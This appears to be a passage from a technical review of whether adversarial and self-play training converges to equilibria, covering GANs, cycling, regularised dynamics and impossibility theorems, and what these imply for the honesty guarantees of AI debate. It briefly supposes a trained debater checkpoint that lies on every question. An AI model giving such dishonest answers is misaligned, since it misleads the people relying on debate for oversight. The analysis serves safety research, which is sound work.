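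The worked example, with $a = -1$ and $c = -3$, is stable unless $x$ learns at least three times as fast as $y$. The game with $c = 0.1$ is stable at equal rates but becomes unstable once $y$ learns ten times as fast as $x$. Instability is the right outcome if $y$ is supposed to respond optimally, because $y$ was at its worst point there. Jin and colleagues illustrate a local minimax point with $-x^2 + 5xy - y^2$, where $a = c = -2$. Training circles this point at equal rates and converges to it if $y$ learns even slightly faster than $x$.

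A fixed ratio gives no such guarantee. Suppose the players play the worked example and the $c = 0.1$ game at the same time, with a separate weight for each game, and their payoffs from the two games are added together. The combined point is stable at equal rates. But $x$ could gain by changing its weight in the first game, and $y$ could gain by changing its weight in the second, so the point is not locally optimal whichever player moves first.

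For prover-estimator debate, the local counterpart of the Stackelberg equilibrium is a local minimax point with the prover as first mover. Jin and colleagues' theorem suggests training the estimator much faster than the prover, but it doesn't specify how much faster. The ratio needed depends on curvatures the developer would have to measure. In the original form of debate, neither model commits first, so a local minimax point is not an obvious substitute for a local equilibrium as the training target.

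A local equilibrium may not exist. Jin and colleagues give the example $f = \sin(x+y)$, which $x$ minimizes and $y$ maximizes. At every stationary point the two players' curvatures are equal, either both $1$ or both $-1$, so either $y$ is at a minimum or $x$ is at a maximum. The points where $x + y = \pi/2$ are still local minimax points, because $y$ can restore the sum after any small move by $x$.

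### A stricter definition of stability

*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) defines "stable" differently, so its statement that stable fixed points are local Nash equilibria doesn't contradict the above. The paper splits the matrix of second derivatives of the players' losses into symmetric and antisymmetric parts. It counts a fixed point as stable if the symmetric part has no negative eigenvalue anywhere near that point.

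In a zero-sum game the mixed derivatives cancel in the symmetric part, leaving $a$ and $-c$. Balduzzi and colleagues' definition therefore requires $a \ge 0$ and $c \le 0$ throughout a neighbourhood, which makes each player's position locally optimal. Their result follows almost directly from the definition.

In the worked example, the symmetric part has eigenvalues $-1$ and $3$. Balduzzi and colleagues call a point unstable only if all the eigenvalues are negative, and they exclude points with mixed signs from their paper's scope. Their result is therefore correct but does not cover the example, where ordinary training still converges to the point.

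The definition used by Balduzzi and colleagues is also looser in that it allows zeros. It counts $(0,0)$ as stable in the game $f = xy$, although they show that plain gradient training circles that point. Saying that training has reached a "stable" point can therefore support a claim about equilibrium only if "stable" is defined.

### An algorithm that converges only to local equilibria

*On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)* (Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry, 2019) changes the training method instead. Its algorithm, local symplectic surgery, removes the rotation in the training dynamics that holds the weights at points where one player could gain by changing its own weights.

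Write $z = (x,y)$ for all the weights, $\omega$ for the vector of slopes $(\partial f/\partial x, -\partial f/\partial y)$, and $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of $\omega$. Ordinary training follows $z' = -\omega$. In its simplest form, the new method follows

$$z' = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\omega + J^\top J^{-1}\omega\right).$$

At a stationary point, the derivative of the expression in brackets is $J + J^\top$. The mixed terms $b$ and $-b$ cancel in this sum, so each player responds only to its own curvature. In the worked example, the equations become $x' = x$ and $y' = -3y$, so any disturbance to $x$ pushes it away from $0$. Because that game has no local equilibrium, $x$ then keeps moving away forever.

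Mazumdar and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions and if no stationary point is borderline, the only points that attract this method are differential Nash equilibria. They also prove that it does not oscillate near them. By contrast, they show that three earlier methods (consensus optimisation, Balduzzi and colleagues' symplectic gradient adjustment, and training the players at different speeds) can converge to the bad point in the game with $c = 0.1$.

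This method requires extra computation. Two networks with a million weights between them give a matrix $J$ with a trillion entries, which is far too large to invert at every update. The practical version instead trains an extra vector, with one entry for each of the players' weights, to approximate $J^{-1}\omega$. This vector has to learn faster than the players. Each update also needs several products of $J$ or its transpose with a vector. Software can compute these without constructing the matrix, and the computation grows with network size at the same rate as in ordinary training, but each update is still slower than one that uses only first derivatives.

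Mazumdar and colleagues tested the method on a game with two weights, three local equilibria and one other stable point. Ordinary training reached any of the four, depending on where it started, while the new method reached only the equilibria. They then trained small networks, with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, to imitate data that formed eight clusters around a circle. The new method learned all eight clusters in each of three runs. Ordinary training collapsed onto part of the distribution in one run, found five clusters in another and succeeded in the third. These were only a few runs on tiny networks, and the theorem does not cover the step sizes they used.

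The guarantee is also only local. Mazumdar and colleagues warn that the method can still cycle elsewhere, and can diverge if there is no equilibrium. It can also be slow to leave the area around the points it is meant to avoid.

### Evidence from generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) provide direct evidence on whether trained networks stop at local equilibria. They were leading image generators in the late 2010s, before diffusion models largely replaced them. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random noise into images, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. The designers want the generator and usually discard the discriminator after training.

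Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, tested whether trained GANs were at local equilibria. They trained three kinds of GAN on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CelebA (celebrity faces), for 200,000 generator updates each. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 updates. At a local equilibrium, small changes to the generator could not have lowered its loss. In all six experiments the loss fell rapidly from the start, and the images lost all their quality.

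So none of the six pairs was at a local equilibrium. The test doesn't establish whether they were at stable points, because the loss would also have fallen if training had not finished. But the collapse of the images shows that the generator's good behaviour depended on the discriminator continuing to adapt.

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, measured curvature to find out what kind of point training reaches. They used two common GAN losses and three datasets: 10,000 samples from a mixture of two bell curves, MNIST, and CIFAR10's small colour photographs. The MNIST runs lasted 100,000 or 200,000 updates, depending on the loss. For each trained pair, they checked that the slopes were small, then computed the largest eigenvalues of the matrix that governs the updates and of each player's curvature matrix.

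Most of the generator-discriminator pairs appeared to be at stable points. But the generator was always at a saddle point of its loss rather than a local minimum, so it could have improved in at least one direction against a frozen discriminator. On CIFAR10 with one of the losses, the discriminator was at a saddle point too. The generators still scored well on image quality, including one that had come to rest at an unstable point.

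The evidence against equilibrium is stronger than the evidence for stability. One clearly negative eigenvalue in a player's own curvature is enough to rule out a local equilibrium, whereas stability depends on all the eigenvalues, and Berard and colleagues computed only the largest. They also picked end points by performance, so training would not necessarily have stopped there. The saddles appeared with both losses, but the attraction theorem for zero-sum games doesn't apply to the non-saturating loss, because that loss doesn't make the game zero-sum.

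Berard and colleagues conclude that a GAN may not need to reach a local equilibrium to be good. This is reasonable for images, because people can judge the generator's output by looking at it. The conclusion applies poorly to debate, where a theorem about equilibrium is the reason to trust answers that nobody can check.

Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that some GAN games have no equilibrium, so a better optimiser would not help training reach one. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the generator can choose its output's mean, $u$, and a standard deviation of at most 1. In the second-order Wasserstein GAN, a standard version, the generator's loss against a best-responding discriminator is the squared transport distance between the two distributions. At a standard deviation of 1, this squared distance is $1 + u^2$, so the generator's best choice is $u =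 0$.

The discriminator's best response to that choice gives higher scores to values far from the centre, because the real data are more spread out. If the discriminator then stays fixed, the generator's loss becomes $1 - u^2$, and moving the mean in either direction lowers it. As in the worked example, a move that lowers a player's loss against a fixed opponent raises it once the opponent responds. Local symplectic surgery would have no point at which to stop in such a game.

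The result holds only if the generator cannot match the data exactly. If it can, an equilibrium exists in which the discriminator gives every input the same score. But a generator that exactly matches a finite set of training images has only memorised them, and practical GANs restrict the generator in ways that prevent this. Farnia and Ozdaglar also found restricted cases that do have equilibria, for instance when the generator's output is too spread out rather than too narrow. The title of the conference version, *Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?*, fits these mixed results better. The theorem also covers only pure strategies, where each player settles on a single network.

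Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed the proximal equilibrium as a replacement. This is a Nash equilibrium of an altered game in which the discriminator may adjust itself before the payoff is calculated, with a penalty proportional to the square of the adjustment. If the penalty is large enough to prevent any adjustment, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If there is no penalty, it is a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the generator moves first. They prove that the optimal generator of a Wasserstein GAN is part of a proximal equilibrium.

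*On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) builds on this work by modifying the duality gap, the GAN counterpart of exploitability. The duality gap suits only training that converges to a Nash equilibrium, but the proximal version can also track convergence when no Nash equilibrium exists. A low proximal duality gap is a weaker guarantee than low exploitability because it is calculated as if the discriminator had already made an adjustment.

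## Training that cycles or only appears to settle

Training can settle at the stable points and equilibria described so far, but it need not settle anywhere. Two models can cycle around an equilibrium indefinitely. A run can also stall at a point where both players could still gain, because its updates have become too small to matter.

### Circling an equilibrium

In the game $f(x,y) = xy$, which $x$ minimises and $y$ maximises, the only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. With step size $\eta$, one simultaneous update of gradient descent-ascent gives

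$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t.$$

If we square both equations and add them, the cross terms cancel, leaving

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, each update multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so after 100 updates the distance is about 1.64 times its starting value. A run of 100 updates that starts at $(1,0)$ circles the equilibrium about one and a half times and ends near $(-1.41, -0.85)$.

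Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't reverse it. With $\eta = 0.01$, the weights need 1,000 updates to turn through the same angle, and their distance from the equilibrium grows by 5%. If the players take turns, so that each update to $y$ uses the new value of $x$, the weights stay on an ellipse around the equilibrium and get no closer to it in the long run.

Rock-paper-scissors has the same pattern. The earlier policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The average payoffs of those moves against it are 0, 0.1 and −0.1. A common update multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta q}$, where $q$ is the move's average payoff, and rescales the results to add to 1. With $\eta = 1$, the new probabilities are about 0.399, 0.331 and 0.271.

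The new policy beats the old one by about 0.006 points per game, but its exploitability has risen from 0.20 to 0.26. Further updates raise paper, then scissors, then rock, and each new policy beats the one before it but is further from the equilibrium. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (Zhong, Zhou and Peng, 2020) reports this cycling in agents trained against their latest opponents in rock-paper-scissors and in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

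### The average policy and the latest one

Suppose a training run cycles through always playing rock, always paper and always scissors, spending equal time on each. The average of its policies plays each move one third of the time and has zero exploitability, but every individual policy has an exploitability of 2, the worst possible.

For a large family of learning rules, the average policy provably converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but the actual policy does not always. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) prove that in games with hidden information, such as poker, the actual policy keeps returning close to where it started if the equilibrium gives every action some probability and the updates are very small. They also cite earlier work in which the same rules converge in some games with a deterministic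 equilibrium, so cycling is mainly a risk when good play has to be unpredictable.

In the $xy$ example, the average of the first 100 positions is about 0.26 from the equilibrium, while the latest position is 1.64 away. A developer who deploys the final network is using the latest position rather than the average.

Deploying the average policy is possible but awkward. A developer can save many checkpoints and draw one at random before each game. Averaging the networks' weights does not generally work, because two networks can represent the same policy with their internal units in a different order, and the averaged weights may not represent that policy. Another option is to train a second network to imitate past play. Neural fictitious self-play does this, but Perolat and colleagues note that it kept two datasets, 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game.

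The distinction between the average policy and the last checkpoint matters for debate even if the honest equilibrium is deterministic. If the average policy lies on 1% of questions, one checkpoint in a hundred could be lying on every question, and that checkpoint could be the last one.

The guarantee for averages also depends on the shape of the payoff $f$. It holds if $f$ is convex in the minimiser's choices and concave in the maximiser's. Payoffs have this shape as functions of move probabilities, but generally not as functions of network weights. In *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) plot examples without this shape in which the average stops at a point where the slopes are not zero.

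### Looking ahead

The updates in $xy$ spiral outwards because each player responds to where the opponent was, and by the time it has moved, the opponent has moved too. The extragradient method takes a trial step first. Both players compute where an ordinary update would put them, measure the slopes there, and then update from their original position using those slopes. In $xy$ this gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta(y_t + \eta x_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta(x_t - \eta y_t).$$

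Each player now has a term that pulls it towards zero. Each update multiplies the squared distance from zero by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the weights are at 0.61 times their starting distance after 100 updates.

Extragradient measures the slopes twice per update. The optimistic method measures them once and uses twice the current slope minus the previous one, which assumes that the slopes will keep changing as they just have. The effect is nearly the same, and in the same game this method also reduces the distance to about 0.61 after 100 updates.

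These calculations use exact slopes, but real training estimates them from samples. Hsieh and colleagues point out that with noisy slopes, both methods can fail to converge even in games as simple as $xy$, unless the developer reduces the noise or adjusts the step sizes.

### Unequal learning rates

A faster-learning opponent helps in some games, such as the example $-x^2 + 5xy - y^2$ above, but not in $xy$. If $x$ uses step size $\eta_x$ and $y$ uses $\eta_y$, the circle becomes an ellipse that grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + \eta_x\eta_y}$ per update. Training with step sizes of 0.01 and 1 therefore diverges as fast as training with both set to 0.1.

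Training one player to a full best response helps the other player. If $y$ is restricted to values between −1 and 1 and responds perfectly before each update of $x$, then $x$ faces the payoff $\lvert x \rvert$ and moves to within one step of zero. But $y$ keeps jumping between −1 and 1. This is acceptable if the developer deploys only $x$ and can train a near-perfect opponent before every update.

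### Past opponents

In fictitious play, each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who starts with rock and breaks ties by keeping the current move plays rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times and paper 12 times. After these 31 rounds, the player's average policy loses about 0.16 points per game to a best response, and that loss shrinks as play continues. The latest policy is always a single move, which loses every game to the right reply. Training against past opponents therefore brings the average policy closer to equilibrium but not the latest one, at least when each response is exact.

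Zhong and colleagues compared this with three other ways of choosing opponents in a simplified football game on a 6-by-9 grid. Agents that trained against a random past version learned slowest, probably because many of their games were against weak players. Zhong and colleagues' own method trains several pairs of agents at once and matches each agent with the opponent in the group that does best against it. Its latest policies converged in small matrix games, and its agents reached higher ratings than those trained by the other methods in football, a five-in-a-row board game and simulated sumo wrestling.

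The ratings came from tournaments among the trained agents, so they do not measure exploitability. The convergence theorem assumes a convex-concave game, and Zhong and colleagues present it as a sanity check that need not hold for neural networks.

### A pull towards a reference policy

Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, adds a fixed reference policy $\rho$, the magnet. At each update, the player chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

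$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q_t(a)] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t),$$

where $q_t(a)$ is the average payoff of action $a$ against the current opponent and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two policies are.

The last penalty keeps the new policy close to the current policy $\pi_t$, which only limits the step size. Without the middle penalty, the update is the same one that spiralled outwards in rock-paper-scissors. The middle penalty, whose strength is $\alpha$, damps the rotation by always pulling the policy towards the same point.

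Sokota and colleagues prove that both players' latest policies converge if $\eta \le \alpha/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest payoff in the game's table. Each update then divides the divergence from the resting point by at least $1 + \eta\alpha$. In games with several moves, the proof requires policies to be expressed as probabilities over sequences of moves.

The resting point is an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, which is usually not an equilibrium of the original game. Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with a lopsided form of matching pennies. Player 1 wins 1 point if both players choose heads, wins 10 if both choose tails, and loses 1 if they differ. Without the penalty, both players choose heads with probability 11/13, or about 0.846, at equilibrium.

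With a pull towards playing heads half the time, the resting point solves

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{13q - 11}{\alpha}, \qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{11 - 13p}{\alpha},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose heads. The last column below applies the theorem with $L = 10$ and the largest permitted step.

| Strength of pull, $\alpha$ | $p$ | $q$ | Exploitability in the original game | Updates that guarantee a hundredfold fall in divergence |
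|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0 | No guarantee |
| 0.1 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.05 | About 46,000 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.45 | About 460 |

A pull ten times weaker leaves a much smaller error but needs a hundred times as many updates under this guarantee. Training with $\alpha = 1$ would converge quickly and repeatably to a policy that a new opponent could beat. If the reference is the language model from before self-play, the pull moves the point where training settles towards that model's behaviour.

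Regularised Nash dynamics, the method that Perolat and colleagues developed, removes this error by moving the reference. It has three steps:

1. Change the rewards so that a player pays a penalty for choosing an action more often than the reference does, and collects the opponent's penalty. The game remains zero-sum.
2. Train until the policies settle in this changed game.
3. Make those policies the new reference and repeat.

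In the lopsided game with $\alpha = 1$, player 1's probability of heads after successive rounds is 0.675, 0.835, 0.879 and 0.869, and it approaches 0.846. Exploitability falls from 0.45 to 0.16, rises to 0.42, and then falls to 0.33, even though the total divergence from the equilibrium shrinks every round.

Perolat and colleagues prove convergence for policies that a table can represent, if each round reaches its resting point. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, which uses a neural network for the same three steps. DeepNash learned to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, at the level of human experts. The paper claims from experiments that DeepNash converges to an approximate equilibrium. Its strong play is evidence for this claim but not proof, because Stratego is much too large for anyone to compute DeepNash's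 exploitability.

*NashDreamer* (2026) reports that magnetic mirror descent itself has no known convergence results when the magnet moves or its pull weakens over time. With a fixed magnet, exploitability generally stays above zero however long training continues.

### Limits on what any method can guarantee

Every guarantee so far assumes a table of actions or a convex-concave payoff, and neither condition normally holds when the players choose network weights. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proved that without these conditions, no gradient method can guarantee convergence from every starting point.

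His theorem covers algorithms he calls reasonable, which meet two conditions. They can stop only where all the slopes are zero, and from random starting weights they avoid strict maxima, points that are worse for every player than anywhere nearby. He constructs a two-player game with smooth losses that rise to infinity as the weights do. A single model with such a loss always has a minimum, but this game's only point with zero slopes is a strict maximum. A reasonable algorithm playing it must therefore either cycle or send both players' losses to infinity.

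That game is not quite zero-sum, because each player's loss includes a term that depends only on its own weight. For zero-sum games, Letcher proves a narrower result about the payoff

$$f(x,y) = xy - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}x^4 - \tfrac{1}{4}y^4.$$

For very small steps of gradient descent-ascent, the distance from the origin changes according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12(x^2+y^2) = x^2 + y^2 - x^4 - y^4.$$

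The right-hand side is positive near the origin and negative far from it. The weights therefore end up in a ring between distances 1 and $\sqrt2$ from the origin, but the origin is the only point with zero slopes. Letcher proves that, for small enough learning rates, extragradient, optimistic updates, symplectic gradient adjustment and several other methods also stay bounded without converging here. If a developer stops such a run, the weights are at a point where at least one player could gain by a small move.

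Training is not guaranteed to converge even when the game has a good point for it to reach. Letcher alters a small region of his first game to turn its strict maximum into a strict minimum, which attracts training from nearby. He can make the region so small that a run with random starting weights misses it with a probability as close to 1 as he likes. The loss for a single model falls at every update until training converges, and his results also imply that no quantity can do this for all such games.

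Hsieh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for noisy training. They assume that the payoff and its slopes change smoothly, that the updates do not push the weights outwards indefinitely, and that the noise averages to zero and has limited variance. The step sizes must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. Under these assumptions, ordinary, extragradient and optimistic training all follow the same continuous path in the long run, so all three have the same attracting cycles.

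Their first example adds a small term to $xy$:

$$f(x,y) = xy + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}y^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}y^4\right).$$

This produces a cycle near the circle $x^2 + y^2 = 4/3$. The cycle attracts training from inside and outside, and the slopes are not zero at any point on it. Extragradient reaches the equilibrium of $xy$ but gets trapped in this cycle. Its inward pull is proportional to the square of the step size, while the outward push near the origin is proportional to the step size, so the push is stronger when the steps are small.

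A second example has a stable solution near $(0.08, 0.4)$, but a repelling cycle surrounds it. Runs that start outside this cycle will probably approach a larger, attracting cycle instead of crossing it. Hsieh and colleagues also tried Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, and several methods that use second derivatives, but none reliably solved both examples.

Neither paper establishes whether large networks behave this way. Their examples have two weights, and the GAN measurements above mostly found points that looked stable. Given the theorems, however, one cannot infer convergence from the choice of algorithm alone.

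*On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) proves a local guarantee for tabular games. If training starts close to an equilibrium that meets a strict stability condition, the latest policies converge to it with high probability. If that equilibrium is also deterministic, they can reach it in finitely many updates. The mixed equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors does not meet the stability condition.

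### What a convergence proof for language models assumes

A recent proof for language models leaves the same gap between the average and latest versions. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses methods such as SPIN, which trains a model to distinguish reference answers from those of its own previous version. The paper treats this as a game between the model and a reward function that scores answers. At the equilibrium, the model's answers match the reference answers.

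They show that after $K$ rounds, the exploitability of the average model and average reward function is at most proportional to $R^2/\sqrt{K}$, where $R$ is the largest reward allowed. Cutting this bound by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many rounds, and their main experiments ran three rounds. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy, that the reward function can represent the true reward, that rewards are bounded, and that each round's optimisation problems are solved exactly.

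Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the average, whereas developers use the last model. This difference matters because the update multiplies the previous policy by an exponential of the reward, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, and penalises distance from the previous version but not from a fixed reference. Their variant of SPIN improved most benchmark scores over the three rounds, which is evidence that the last model was useful but not that it was near the equilibrium.

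### Curves that flatten without convergence

If the learning rate decays too fast, training stops wherever the weights happen to be, even if that is not an equilibrium. Suppose training on $xy$ starts at $(1,0)$ with a step size of 0.1 that shrinks by 1% after each update. The step sizes add up to only 10, which limits how far the weights can rotate around the equilibrium. They stop near $(-1.09, -0.69)$, further from the equilibrium than they started, and both players could still gain by moving. A different decay rate would have left them somewhere else. This is why the theorems above require step sizes with an infinite sum.

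Training can look finished even under a schedule that meets this requirement. With a step size of $1/n$ at update $n$, each lap around the equilibrium multiplies the total number of updates by about 535. A run that has completed 1,000 updates will need roughly another 534,000 to go around once, so its curves will be nearly flat over any ordinary stretch of training.

Training can stall at any learning rate once the policy has lost its randomness. If both copies of a model always play rock, every game is a draw, and the sampled games contain no evidence that paper would win. The reward curve is flat even though the policy is as exploitable as possible.

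Nearly deterministic policies are almost as stuck. If a network choosing between two actions gives the better one a probability of one in a million, the gradient that would raise this probability is proportional to the probability itself. With a payoff difference of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the policy needs about ten million updates to recover, even with exact gradients. Gradients estimated from sampled games are also very noisy, because the informative action almost never occurs. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* limits this noise by making the players choose a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$. This keeps the variance to an amount proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, but adds a bias proportional to $\varepsilon$.

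Small gradients can be misleading in language-model training too. Li and colleagues found that SPIN's gradient quickly fell from around 10,000 to around 0.0001. SPIN's usual loss flattens when the model easily separates the two sets of answers, with a slope of about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. If this flattening caused the drop, the gradient vanished because the previous version's answers were easy to tell from the reference answers, whereas at the equilibrium they would be indistinguishable.

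## When a local equilibrium is also a global one

If training settles at a local equilibrium, neither model can gain from a small change to its own weights, but a large change might still help. The safety case for debate has to rule this out, because its theorem about honest answers holds only if a model could gain at most a tiny amount by switching to any other policy. In one class of games, a short proof shows that every local equilibrium is also global.

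### Mixing whole strategies

Take a game whose payoffs fit in a table, and let $A_{ij}$ be what player 1 earns by playing strategy $i$ against strategy $j$. If player 1 chooses strategies with probabilities $p$ and player 2 with probabilities $q$, player 1's expected payoff is

$$u_1(p,q) = \sum_{i,j} p_i A_{ij} q_j.$$

With $q$ fixed, this is linear in $p$. Now suppose that some other mix $p'$ would earn player 1 an extra $G$. Player 1 can move a small fraction $t$ of the way towards it, and by linearity

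$$u_1\big((1-t)p + tp',\, q\big) = u_1(p,q) + tG.$$

The gain $tG$ is positive however small $t$ is, so if a distant strategy is better, a nearby one is too. A player who cannot gain from a small move therefore cannot gain from any move. The same holds for player 2, so every local equilibrium is global.

Small errors grow when we extend a local result to a global one. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, moving 1% of the way to always playing paper gains 0.001, while moving the whole way gains 0.1. A developer who tests only 1% moves must therefore detect gains a hundred times smaller than those from moving the whole way. For a tolerance of 0.00004, as in the worked example for prover-estimator debate, that means detecting a gain of 0.0000004.

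The proof requires that the payoff be linear and that any mixture of two allowed strategies also be allowed. In a game with several turns, the table therefore has to list complete plans for the game. If a player instead sets a separate probability at each turn, those probabilities are multiplied together in the payoff, which is then no longer linear. When the strategy is set by network weights, the game is even further from meeting the proof's conditions.

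### Two valleys in the weights

Let $x$ be the minimising player's weight and $y$ the maximising player's, with the payoff

$$f(x,y) = (x^2-1)^2 + 0.3x - y^2.$$

The slope in $y$ is zero only at $y = 0$. The slope in $x$ is $4x(x^2-1) + 0.3$, which is zero at three values of $x$.

| $x$ | $f(x,0)$ | Second derivative in $x$ | What $x$ has reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.960 | 0.294 | 7.1 | A local minimum |
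| 0.075 | 1.011 | −3.9 | The hill between the valleys |
| −1.036 | −0.305 | 8.9 | The global minimum |

Gradient descent with small steps ends at $x = 0.960$ if the weight $x$ starts above 0.075. This happens 48% of the time if the starting weight is drawn uniformly between −2 and 2. The minimising player could then lower the objective by about 0.60 by moving to $x = -1.036$, but small steps would first have to raise it from 0.294 to 1.011.

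The point $(0.960, 0)$ would pass every local test described so far. It is a differential Nash equilibrium, the strict kind that attracts ordinary training in a zero-sum game. Local symplectic surgery, the method designed to stop only at local equilibria, would also stop there.

If the player could choose between two networks at random, its average payoff would again be linear in the probability of choosing each one. Using the network at −1.036 1% of the time would lower that average by 0.006, so the wrong valley is not a local best response among mixtures. But gradient descent changes the weights of one network and does not search mixtures. The double oracle algorithm can search them once it has found the second network, but in practice it looks for that network by reinforcement learning, which can stop in the same valley.

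The opponent does not cause this failure. It is an ordinary local minimum, which might also occur when training a single model. People who train single models usually accept it, because a slightly worse loss means a slightly worse model. In debate, however, the argument for honesty may no longer apply at all, since it holds only near the global equilibrium.

### Tables with several turns

A guarantee can still hold without linearity if the slopes always show how much a player could gain. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2020) proves such a result for zero-sum stochastic games. In these games the players move through a finite number of states and act simultaneously in each, and every turn has some chance of being the last. Each policy is a table of probabilities, one for each action in each state.

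With the opponent fixed, the amount that the minimising player could still gain is at most

$$C\left(\frac{1}{\zeta}\,D + \frac{2\varepsilon_x}{\zeta^3}\right).$$

Here $D$ is the largest gain that the slopes predict for a move towards any other policy, $\zeta$ is the smallest chance that the game ends on a given turn, and $\varepsilon_x$ is the share of the player's actions that are random. $C$ measures how hard it is to reach the states that a best response would visit. If $C$ is finite and there is little random play, a policy with nearly flat slopes is nearly a best response. Under these conditions the double well could not occur, because its wrong valley has a slope of zero but a remaining gain of 0.60.

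Everything turns on $C$. Suppose a debater can open with an unfamiliar argument, which costs 0.1 points, and earns 1 point if it then finds the right follow-up. It opens this way with probability $r$ and would find the follow-up with probability $s$, so its expected payoff is

$$r(s - 0.1).$$

The best policy sets both probabilities to 1 and earns 0.9. But at $r = s = 0$, no small change raises the score. Opening more often loses points because the follow-up is missing, and a better follow-up earns nothing because the debater never opens. With exact gradients and small steps, training ends at $r = 0$ if the two probabilities initially sum to less than 0.1.

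Now let one debate in ten begin just after the opening. The payoff becomes

$$0.9\,r(s-0.1) + 0.1\,s,$$

and its slope in $s$ is always at least 0.1. The follow-up improves until $s$ passes 0.1, after which opening pays as well, and training reaches the best policy from any start. The coefficient $C$ captures this difference by comparing how often a best response visits each state with how often games start there. It is infinite in the first version of the game and about 5 in the second. A developer could start some debates in the middle, but would need to know which middles matter.

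For the full game, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich require the players to learn at very different rates. To bring the slower player within $\varepsilon$ of the value of the game, its learning rate must be proportional to $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ and the faster player's to $\varepsilon^6$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, the faster player learns about 30,000 times as fast as the slower one. The result covers the slower player's policies only on average over training, and a developer would need a second run with the roles swapped to get a good policy for the other player. They write that it is an important open problem whether any such method can guarantee a good policy at the last checkpoint.

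The number of games required is polynomial in the number of states, which is little help in debate because it has far too many states to list. The constants are large even in small games. If every turn has a 10% chance of being the last, the second term in the bound is at least $2000\,\varepsilon_x$, so reducing it to 0.01 allows at most one random action in 200,000. The theorem also covers only policies stored as tables of probabilities. The paper leaves even linear function approximation, which is much simpler than a neural network, to future work.

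### Wide networks

A more recent theorem covers small neural networks. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) study games with a hidden convex-concave structure, meaning that the payoff is convex in one network's outputs and concave in the other's, even though it is not convex-concave in their weights. They give conditions on the starting weights, network width and training method under which two-layer networks converge to a global equilibrium. To their knowledge, this is the first such result for games between two-layer networks.

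The proof shows that sufficiently wide networks satisfy, with high probability, a two-sided Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. For the minimising player this means that, for some constant $\mu > 0$,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\nabla_x f(x,y)\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \mu\left(f(x,y) - \min_{x'} f(x',y)\right),$$

and a matching inequality holds for the maximiser. As in the tabular result, a player with a flat slope has nothing left to gain. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also bound how far the weights can travel when the two players take turns to update, since the condition is of no use if training wanders out of the region where it holds.

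This is the best theoretical reason to hope that large networks avoid poor local equilibria, and it fits the paper's observation that simple gradient methods often converge in practice, which older theory does not explain. But the setting is still very different from debate. A language model has many more than two layers and begins self-play from pretrained weights. The payoff in debate depends on products of probabilities over hundreds of tokens, so the hidden convexity would itself need a proof.

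### Teams that share a payoff

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different class of games, in which all players receive the same payoff and players in interchangeable roles use the same policy, as when several robots run one program. It proves that if no small change to the shared policy raises the payoff, then no single player can raise it by any change to its own policy.

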